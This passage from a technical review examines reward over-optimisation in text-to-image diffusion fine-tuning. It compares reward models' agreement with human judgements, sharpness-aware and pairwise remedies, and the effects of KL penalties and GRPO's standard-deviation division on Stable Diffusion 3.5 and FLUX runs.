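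DRaFT trains much faster than DDPO, and *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, also reports that reward-gradient methods train faster. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT and the similar method ReFL reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped sharply.

It is much less clear whether reward gradients do more damage for the same gain in score. In the same experiments, DDPO never reached a comparable aesthetic score, but its diversity still collapsed rapidly. PPO with a KL penalty stopped following its prompts at an average score of only 6.63, although its three runs varied widely. DRaFT on SDXL, by contrast, reached an aesthetic score of 7.18 and an ImageReward of 0.91, slightly above the pretrained model's ImageReward of 0.88. Its DreamSim diversity fell by a third, from 0.72 to 0.48, so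 it suffered diversity collapse without semantic collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that training speed matters. They ran DDPO with 2 updates per round and with 100. The faster version gained reward sooner and over-optimised more, even though both used a policy gradient. The learning rates differed too, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. SQDF, which follows the reward's gradient instead, still kept its pictures closer to their prompts than PPO did.

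When training is fast, a developer can miss the useful part of a run by inspecting samples too rarely. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. If DRaFT's 200-fold speed advantage applies to the number of scored images, DRaFT would need about 250, so inspecting samples after every 1,000 images could be too infrequent.

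## Whether reward models notice bad images

Reward drift requires a reward model that scores some images too highly and a training process that finds those images. In the animal experiments, the evidence for such errors came mostly from the scores of held-out reward models, which make errors of their own. Researchers can measure the error exactly only in a task where they know the true reward.

### An experiment with a known true reward

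Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, created such a task by inventing the true reward. They took ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs, and replaced its last layer with random weights that output a single number. The score is arbitrary but consistent, and seems to be higher for colourful natural scenes than for dull, monochrome pictures. They scored the CIFAR-10 training photographs this way, added a little noise to the scores, and trained a reward model to predict the noisy scores from the photographs.

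The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept its original weights. Instead, Yuan and colleagues conditioned the model on a target score y during sampling. At each denoising step, they added a term to the model's usual direction:

(1/σ²)·(y − μ(xₜ))·∇μ(xₜ)

Here μ(xₜ) is the reward that the reward model predicts from the noisy image xₜ, and 1/σ² sets the strength of the guidance. The added push is proportional to the distance between the target and the predicted reward, so a higher target makes the push stronger.

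They tried five targets between 1 and 16 at five guidance strengths, generating 100 images for each combination from the prompt "A nice photo". At every strength, raising the target increased the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. Sample images for other prompts became more vivid as the target rose, but their quality eventually declined.

The gap therefore does not depend on fine-tuning. This set-up may exaggerate it, because the reward model was trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, which look very different from Stable Diffusion's images. Human-preference models are trained on generated images, which are closer to the images they score.

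Yuan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the true reward falls short of the target. When the true reward is linear, the part of the bound due to the reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labelled examples but, at high targets, grows roughly in proportion to the target. More labels therefore allow a higher target before the error becomes serious. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to labels that record which of two samples a person prefers.

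In a simulation with artificial data, the average true reward at first rose almost linearly with the target, then fell as the target kept increasing. It fell because the samples had moved away from the data, which the true reward penalises.

### Agreement with human labels

For real images nobody can write down the true reward, so researchers compare reward models with human judgements. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this purpose called TIA2, which has 550 prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority said it did for about 42% of the 27,500 images.

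The table gives the probability that a reward model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The mixed prompts come from existing collections, the counting prompts specify one to six objects of the same kind, and the pair prompts specify two different objects.

| Reward | Mixed (100 prompts) | Counting (150) | Pairs (300) |
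|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Kim and colleagues developed a correction called TextNorm. CLIP and BLIP-2, general vision-language models not trained on human preferences, agreed least with people. ImageReward did well on mixed prompts and pairs, but on counting prompts it ranked a bad image above a good one about a third of the time.

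Optimisation magnifies such errors. Kim and colleagues first tested this without changing the model's weights, by generating n = 16, 64 or 256 images for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence of the selected images' distribution from the model's original distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 images and 4.5 for 256. With BLIP-2 as the reward model, the selected images got worse as n grew. With CLIP, some became less realistic, and with ImageReward, some showed only part of an object.

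They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts in two ways, by reward-weighted training on the best 10 of 100 images per prompt and by DDPO. In their example images, optimising any of the four existing rewards too far damaged both the match to the prompt and the image quality. Some images lacked a requested object, while others showed the wrong number of objects or included ones the prompt did not mention.

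Kim and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation is especially noticeable with rewards that agree poorly with human judgements. This is plausible, but the evidence for CLIP and BLIP-2 consists of example images, because the human evaluation of fine-tuned models covered only two existing rewards, ImageReward and PickScore. The team also used each training reward to choose the checkpoint for the model trained on it. They took the earliest checkpoint at which the most images outscored the original model's. A poor reward could therefore both misdirect training and lead to a bad choice of checkpoint.

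### Scoring an image against contrasting prompts

TextNorm estimates how confident a reward model is that an image fits its prompt rather than a similar one. For a prompt such as "two dogs", the developer writes contrasting prompts c₁ to cₘ, such as "three dogs" or "two cats". Simple rules are enough for counting prompts. For more complex ones, Kim and colleagues had a language model write the alternatives, guided by examples of mistakes that image generators often make. The reward model scores the same image x against every prompt, and a softmax turns the scores into a number between 0 and 1:

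r̃(x, c) = exp(r(x, c)/τ) / ( exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(x, cⱼ)/τ) )

The temperature τ determines how much a small difference in score matters. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs", the only contrasting prompt is "three dogs", and τ is 0.01. These invented scores illustrate the correction:

| Image | Score for "two dogs" | Score for "three dogs" | TextNorm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
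| Three dogs | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For the prompt "two dogs", the original reward scores an image of three dogs slightly higher than the correct image. TextNorm reverses this ranking because the image of three dogs fits the contrasting prompt better.

Kim and colleagues then averaged the TextNorm scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For mixed and counting prompts, they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the two. The choice of contrasting prompts mattered. Across all prompts, PickScore alone scored 0.764 on the measure in the benchmark table. Random contrasting prompts lowered this to 0.641, while those from the language model raised it to 0.780. Adding ImageReward raised it further to 0.822.

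Most of the gain therefore came with the addition of ImageReward. No test combined the two models' original scores, so it is unclear how much the contrasting prompts contributed to the final result. Kim and colleagues also used TIA2 to tune the temperature and the penalty, so TextNorm's results on TIA2 may be slightly too favourable.

Kim and colleagues asked three people to compare images from the fine-tuned models. After reward-weighted training, they preferred TextNorm's images for matching the prompt about twice as often as those from the existing rewards, and image quality was similar. After DDPO, TextNorm's advantage in matching prompts was even larger, but image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the TIA2 annotators had mainly judged the match to the prompt, and DDPO optimised that more aggressively.

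The formula suggests another reason. If a quality of the image adds the same amount b to its score for every prompt, then exp(b/τ) multiplies every term in the fraction and cancels. TextNorm therefore removes any such bonus, whether it is undeserved, as for bright colours, or deserved, as for a sharp, well-formed picture. An aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, would become the constant 1/(m + 1). A developer who trains on TextNorm needs a separate reward for image quality.

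### Pairs of clean and flawed images

An image can match its prompt and still show a hand with seven fingers. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reward models give lower scores to images with such artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. They measured each reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half.

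| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

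MANIQA and DeQA measure image quality, and Grounding DINO is an object detector. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. UnifiedReward scores both image quality and how well the image matches its prompt. ArtifactReward is the detector that Hong and colleagues developed.

Random guessing would get 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points for 202 pairs, so the 53% for HPS is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are more than two standard errors below 50%, so they tended to score the flawed image higher on these pairs.

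The accuracies do not distinguish ties from wrong choices. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because an object with a distorted shape is often still detectable. In the other 59 pairs, it scored the clean image higher 46 times. In GRPO, a tie between two images would neither favour nor discourage the flaw. HPS had no ties, and it scored the flawed image higher in 94 pairs, which would have pushed training towards that image.

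ArtifactReward relies on an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no change to its weights. Given an image and a question about unrealistic artefacts, the model assigns probabilities to the answers "yes" and "no". The reward is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Hong and colleagues automatically improved the question's wording, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, the procedure collected images the model had misclassified, used them to criticise and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper does not state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used for tuning, so the 80% may be too high.

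### Training on rewards that miss artefacts

Hong and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro on several of these rewards. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, so it generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, instead of by removing noise. The runs are therefore better evidence about the rewards than about how diffusion models respond to them.

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images, while training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Artefacts appeared with every reward. Examples included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the existing rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score during training, and combining HPS with Grounding DINO did not solve the problem.

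The effect on realism depended on the size of the model. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o judges the images, training the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPS raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452. The same reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its score for matching the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. One explanation is that HPS can correct obvious faults in a weak model, but the reward's own errors matter more once those faults are rare.

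Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism to 0.576 for the smaller model and 0.661 for the larger one. The aesthetic rating fell, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the smaller model, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colours. GPT-4o's ratings are a useful held-out check, but GPT-4o is another vision-language model, and people might have judged the images differently.

### Sharp peaks in the reward

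These tests reveal errors in reward models but do not explain how training leads to images that exploit them. For methods that follow the gradient of the reward, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) suggests that the cause is similar to that of adversarial examples, where tiny changes to a photograph make a classifier give the wrong answer. Slight changes to the pixels can also raise a reward model's score steeply, even if the picture looks no better, and the gradient points towards such changes.

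They define sharpness as the largest drop in the reward r within a small distance ρ of an image, averaged over images:

S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], where ‖ε‖ < ρ

Sharpness is estimated by moving the image one step of length ρ against the reward gradient and measuring how much its score drops. For a small step, the drop is approximately ρ·‖∇r(x)‖, so sharpness mostly measures the length of the gradient. If two images both score 0.30, but an invisible change lowers one to 0.29 and the other to 0.20, the second image's score is less trustworthy.

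Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness during training. Held-out scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. They present this as a correlation with human preference, but both scores come from reward models. A correlation within a training run is also weak evidence of causation, because any quantity that rises steadily will correlate negatively with one that falls steadily.

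One remedy leaves the reward model unchanged but replaces each image's reward with the lowest reward among nearby images, which removes narrow peaks in the reward. In practice, each update shifts the image and the diffusion model's weights slightly in the directions that lower the reward, then computes the training gradient at the shifted point.

Flattening the reward helped AlignProp most. On the HPSv2 test prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised the training reward from 23.6 to 24.9, but PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2. With the flattened reward, the training reward reached 32.0 and PickScore rose to 21.5. For DRaFT, switching from the ordinary to the flattened reward raised the training reward from 26.9 to 28.3 and PickScore from 20.7 to 20.9.

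The training reward rose too, so the methods were not compared at matched reward. Ordinary AlignProp had made little progress on its own objective, so part of the improvement may come from more effective training. But PickScore also rose, which suggests that the extra training reward did not come only from errors specific to HPSv2. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants preferred the versions trained with flattening in 57% to 68% of comparisons, though Kim and Sim caution that the study is too small for definite conclusions.

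Flattening can correct only errors that disappear after a small change to the image. An extra limb is a large defect, and if a reward model fails to penalize extra limbs in general, the reward can be high across a broad region with no sharp peak. Kim and Sim report fewer malformed bodies in their sample images but do not count them, and they have not tested flattening with policy-gradient methods.

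### Images with more detail than the prompt

A reward can also be too low for good images. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that rewards built on CLIP and similar models undervalue images with rich detail. A short prompt describes only part of a detailed picture, so in their account extra detail weakens the match between the two. They approximate the CLIP score as

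I(v; t) / √( I(t)·I(v) )

where I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v) the information in the image, and I(v; t) the information they share. If an image contains all 4 units of information in a prompt and 5 units of extra detail, the score is 4/√(4·9), or about 0.67. With 12 units of extra detail it falls to 4/√(4·16) = 0.5, although the image still shows everything in the prompt. The formula is only a rough model of CLIP, whose score is a cosine between two learned feature vectors.

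Ba and colleagues had a language model expand 360,000 short prompts, then generated a detailed image from each expanded prompt. They compared these images with images that people had preferred in an older collection. CLIP scored the detailed image higher 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%.

Ba and colleagues assumed the detailed image was always better, so these figures do not measure agreement with people. The images also came from newer generators, so the comparison mixes detail with other differences in quality. Two of the team's own reward models chose the detailed image every time, which suggests the two groups were easy to tell apart. Even if the detailed image was always better, HPSv2 and PickScore usually ranked it correctly.

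Another comparison used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for both kinds of prompt. Images from the expanded prompts had lower average CLIP scores (0.326 compared with 0.340) and ImageReward scores (0.914 compared with 0.955), while HPSv2 and PickScore hardly changed. The evidence for a bias against detail is therefore stronger for CLIP and ImageReward than for the other two. But some of the difference could be justified, since the generator may neglect part of the original request when the prompt is expanded.

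Ba and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on each reward with DRaFT. The CLIP run collapsed, and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. ImageReward barely changed the images, and HPSv2 mainly changed their tone. PickScore added detail, contrary to what a bias against detail would predict, but it distorted colours and styles. The PickScore model's GenEval score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, even though it had the highest aesthetic score of the fine-tuned models.

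Their alternative uses two models. The first scores how fully an image shows what the prompt describes. Its training labels stop rising once the CLIP score reaches a threshold, so extra detail isn't penalized. The second takes only the image as input and is trained to rank the detailed pictures highest. The reward is the product of the two scores, so it still depends partly on the prompt. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, and the model trained on this reward won 67% of comparisons with the original model and 71% with the PickScore-trained one.

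## Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to compose scenes and spell words

Rewards based on counting objects or recognizing letters make fewer mistakes than learned reward models, but they don't measure most of the picture. Experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show how training with these rules can affect the rest.

### Rewards that follow a rule

Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, trained the model on two tasks of this kind. For scene composition, they generated prompts from GenEval's templates, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", and used more of the types that the model did worst on. Of every 17 training prompts, seven were about position and five about counting. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the object detector finds three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For position and colour, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for placing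 or colouring them correctly.

GPT-4o generated 20,000 training prompts for the spelling task, each describing a sign with particular text. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75 because one of its four letters is wrong.

These scores are hard to raise without learning the task. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, and its score on those rose from 0.64 before fine-tuning to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. But if the prompt asks for a bench beside a bear, a picture that shows them gets full marks even if the background is blurred, and so does a correctly spelled sign in a noisy, ugly picture.

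### Making a flow sampler random

Flow-GRPO gives each sampling step a probability by adding noise to the flow model's deterministic sampler. To move from time t to t − Δ, the noisy sampler computes

x_new = xₜ − Δ·v − Δ·(σ²/2t)·ε̂ + σ√Δ·z

where v is the velocity that the network predicts, z is fresh Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength, and ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)·v. Since xₜ mixes image and noise in known proportions, and v estimates the difference between them, ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise already in xₜ. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The last term adds new noise, and the one before it removes some of the old noise to compensate.

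Because each step is now a Gaussian draw, the KL divergence between a step of the fine-tuned model and the same step of the pretrained model has a simple form:

KL = ‖m − m₀‖² / (2σ²Δ)

Here m and m₀ are the two models' means for the next noisy image. Their difference is proportional to the difference in velocity, so the penalty takes the form of a squared velocity difference. Passaro and colleagues note that the KL divergence between whole sampling paths is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. A small value therefore guarantees a small output shift, but the shift can also be small when the value is large.

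Liu and colleagues set the noise strength to σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. At a = 0.1, the sampler explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Far higher values of a ruined the images, so every image scored zero and training failed.

Sampling the training images in only 10 steps made training more than four times faster. The images had visible artefacts, shifted colours and blurred detail, but this did not lower the final reward, probably because GRPO only compares images made in the same way.

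### With and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained the model on each task with and without a KL penalty, then calculated held-out scores on DrawBench prompts. Higher is better in every column, so a higher DeQA score means fewer distortions and damaged textures.

| Model | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.63 scenes, 0.59 spelling | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
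| Scenes, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Scenes, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Spelling, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Spelling, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The penalty hardly changed the task scores. On GenEval, the penalised model's score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and its counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95. The penalty had a much larger effect on the held-out scores. Without it, all of them fell on both tasks, and DeQA fell by almost a third on scene composition. With it, ImageReward rose above its pretrained level and the others stayed close to theirs.

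Liu and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty caused very little reward hacking. The table supports this for image quality but has no measure of diversity, which they judged from example images. When they trained on PickScore without a penalty, quality scores did not fall, but different seeds produced almost the same picture in a single style. The penalty prevented this in their examples. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity and found that it dropped substantially with every method they compared at a GenEval score of about 0.95.

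### The same tasks with diversity measured

He and colleagues trained baselines for their method, GARDO, on the same two tasks and reported a diversity score, the average cosine distance between the DINOv3 features of images from the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100. They trained for 2,000 steps on scenes and 600 on spelling, and again calculated the held-out scores on DrawBench. The third column shows whether training divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

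| Training | β | Division | GenEval | Spelling | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Scenes | 0 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Scenes | 0 | No | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Scenes | 0.01 | No | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Spelling | 0 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
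| Spelling | 0 | No | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Spelling | 0.01 | No | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Without a penalty, training on scenes raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73, and diversity fell by more than a quarter. Images for the training prompts were noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Training on spelling did less damage to HPSv3 and diversity, but the model drifted in scene composition, an ability that a rule can check, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

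The penalised models kept HPSv3 slightly above its pretrained level and diversity slightly below. He and colleagues also stopped dividing by the standard deviation when training these models, so the fair comparison is with the unpenalised run that made the same change, rather than with the standard unpenalised runs. Compared with that run, the penalty raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 10.17 and diversity from 15.91 to 21.73 on scenes. On spelling, it raised HPSv3 from 8.32 to 9.89 and diversity from 19.37 to 21.32.

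Even this comparison is between models with different rewards. The penalised scenes model had reached only 0.81, while the unpenalised one had reached 0.94. The unpenalised model must have passed through 0.81 earlier in training, but the table does not show how its images looked then.

Both teams' unpenalised runs reached 0.95 on GenEval. ImageReward started at nearly the same value in both runs, but fell to 0.44 in one and 0.73 in the other. Damage can evidently vary a good deal between runs with the same task score, so small differences in either table deserve little weight.

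### When nearly equal scores get full-sized advantages

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example of how GRPO's division by the standard deviation can go wrong. Suppose two groups of four images receive these CLIP scores:

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
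| Wide gaps | 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.0112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Narrow gaps | 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

If the scorer's typical error is 0.002, the order of the images in the first group is mostly reliable, and the order in the second is mostly due to chance. Yet both groups influence the model equally. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.015 in the first group and 0.0015 in the second, so the second group's unreliable differences would have a tenth of the influence.

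Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, because the division scales the reward term but not the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the reward's effect on the model becomes four times stronger, so β = 0.04 with the division is equivalent to β = 0.01 without it. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the reward's effect becomes 100 times stronger and the same penalty has very little influence. The division therefore weakens the penalty relative to the reward most when the reward differences are least meaningful. It also means that the two teams' β values can't be compared directly.

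A rule-based reward has less noise to magnify. If 23 of 24 images pass and one fails, the failing image gets an advantage of −4.8, but it did actually fail. Partial credit is riskier. If 23 signs score 1 and the text reader misreads one letter out of 20 on the last, that sign scores 0.95 and also gets an advantage of −4.8, the same as if it had been illegible.

Work on language models fits this distinction. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the division improves both quality and diversity when rewards are noisy and closely clustered, but makes little difference when they are sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient for language-model agents. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound, other things being equal.

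### Removing the division

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. When He and colleagues did this, all their held-out scores improved on both tasks and the training reward fell by only 0.01, but the gains were small. On scenes, the change closed about a twentieth of the gap between the standard unpenalised run and the penalised run in both HPSv3 and diversity. On spelling, where partial credit depends on single letters, it closed about an eighth of the gap in HPSv3 and more than a third of the gap in diversity. He and colleagues describe the change as useful but insufficient.

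Leaving out the division makes the size of the updates depend on the scale of the reward. Sun and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which all prompts share, so a group with tiny reward differences keeps its small advantages. They also argue that advantages proportional to the reward difference still let through too much noise, so they raise the difference to a power greater than 1. If that power were 2, for example, the wide-gap group above would have 100 times the influence of the narrow one, instead of 10 times.

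The scale problem can be serious when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools and rewarded it for both correct calls and correct formatting. With the usual division, an average of 76% of its answers over five runs had the right format, compared with none without it. Adding a second reward to GenEval or the spelling task could cause a similar imbalance, though nobody has shown this.

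### Pairwise preferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, replace the scores altogether. For each prompt, a vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. An image's reward is its win rate,

wᵢ = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of images in the group. They trained FLUX.1 [dev] with groups of eight, which takes 28 comparisons per prompt.

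The Pref-GRPO paper calls the problem with ordinary scores an "illusory advantage" and argues that win rates solve it because they spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is never tiny. But Pref-GRPO still divides by that standard deviation, which cancels much of the benefit. In both groups of the CLIP example, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly as before, so nearly equal images still get full-sized advantages.

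Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. If one of eight images scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its ordinary advantage is about 2.65, but under a strict ranking it is 1.53 however large the lead. An image that scores exceptionally high because of an error in the reward model therefore gets a smaller advantage. A model that compares two images may also judge small differences more accurately than one that scores each image alone.

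To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained one version on ordinary UnifiedReward scores and another on win rates calculated from those scores.

| FLUX.1 [dev] trained on | GenEval (%) | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 62.9 | 1.27 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 67.3 | 1.38 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 68.1 | 1.39 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
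| Win rates from direct comparisons | 70.5 | 1.44 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Training on UnifiedReward scores gradually made the images unnaturally dark. Training on win rates computed from the same scores largely prevented this in the example images, which is the best evidence that ranking itself helps. But the held-out scores barely changed, and most of the numerical gain came from switching to direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor, but based on the held-out scores, the better judge mattered at least as much.

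Wang and colleagues also randomly flipped 10% of the comparison results during training. GenEval fell only from 70.5% to 70.1%, so the method tolerates occasional wrong judgements. But random flips are a mild test, because a judge that consistently prefers dark or oversaturated images would push every group in the same direction.

He et al. object that pairwise comparison takes a lot of computation and works only with preference models. The added computation seems manageable for small groups. With eight images per prompt, calculating the rewards on Wang et al.'s hardware took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 experiments used groups of 24, which would require 276 comparisons per prompt.

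Any numerical score can be turned into win rates, so the objection about generality is only partly right. With a strict pass/fail reward, however, all passing images have the same win rate and all failing ones have a win rate of zero, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. Direct comparisons by a preference model would change the advantages, but they would be less reliable than the count they replaced.

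No experiment compares the two remedies on the same model and reward. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages only slows a model's progress towards an unreliable score, and the small gains on GenEval from removing the division are consistent with that. But their method hasn't been tested on rule-based rewards, and they report no diversity scores. Removing the division is therefore better supported for scenes and spelling. Neither remedy has nearly as much effect as a KL penalty in He and colleagues' runs.

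### Does the penalty only slow learning?

He and colleagues argue that a KL penalty ties the model to a version of itself that is worse at the task, which slows training and discourages new solutions. The penalty did slow training. After the same number of steps, the penalised models scored 13 points lower on GenEval and 6 points lower on spelling than the unpenalised runs that also omitted the division.

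The evidence that a penalty prevents new solutions is weaker. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then tested them on ten or eleven, which the pretrained model could almost never draw.

| β | Accuracy, 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

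After 2,000 steps, the model trained with the strong penalty was less accurate than the unpenalised model on all the numbers tested. The model trained with the weak penalty was 21 points less accurate than the unpenalised model on the numbers in the training prompts but almost as accurate on ten and eleven, so the unpenalised model's extra accuracy did not carry over to these larger numbers.

Liu and colleagues' penalised model eventually reached the same GenEval score as the unpenalised one, with much better images. They therefore reject the more damaging objection that penalised models produce better images only because they have learned less, which would mean a developer could get the same result by stopping an unpenalised run early. Their comparison would be stronger if it used the first checkpoint at which each model reached 0.95, since training an unpenalised model beyond that point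 can further degrade its images without raising its score.

In another test, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the velocity directly and does not need step probabilities. They let one penalised run continue for three times as long.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
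| Pretrained | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| β = 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

The penalised model's GenEval score of 0.90 was close to the unpenalised model's, and its HPSv3 was still above the pretrained level. A four-point difference on GenEval is unlikely to explain an HPSv3 gap of more than four points, so the penalty did more than slow training. Even with the penalty, HPSv3 and the aesthetic score both fell between 400 and 1,200 steps as GenEval rose. Diversity had already dropped by more than a third when GenEval was only 0.72. A penalty that protects image quality can therefore still leave a model with far less variety, and the result may depend on the training method as much as on β.

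Theory also suggests that the GRPO model's score could have risen above 0.81 with more training. With β = 0.01 and no division, raising the average reward from 0.81 to 0.95 improves the objective as long as it adds less than 14 nats of KL divergence between sampling paths. In the earlier pass/fail illustration, the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 needed only 0.29 nats. Real training needs more divergence than that ideal case, but it would have to need far more for the penalty to stop progress at 0.81.

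The delay still makes training more expensive. He and colleagues report about 49 seconds per training step on eight A800 GPUs, so 2,000 steps take about 27 hours. If a penalised GRPO run also needed three times as many steps, it would take more than three days. GARDO is designed to avoid this delay by applying the penalty only to images whose scores look untrustworthy.

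## FLUX.1 trained on a human-preference score

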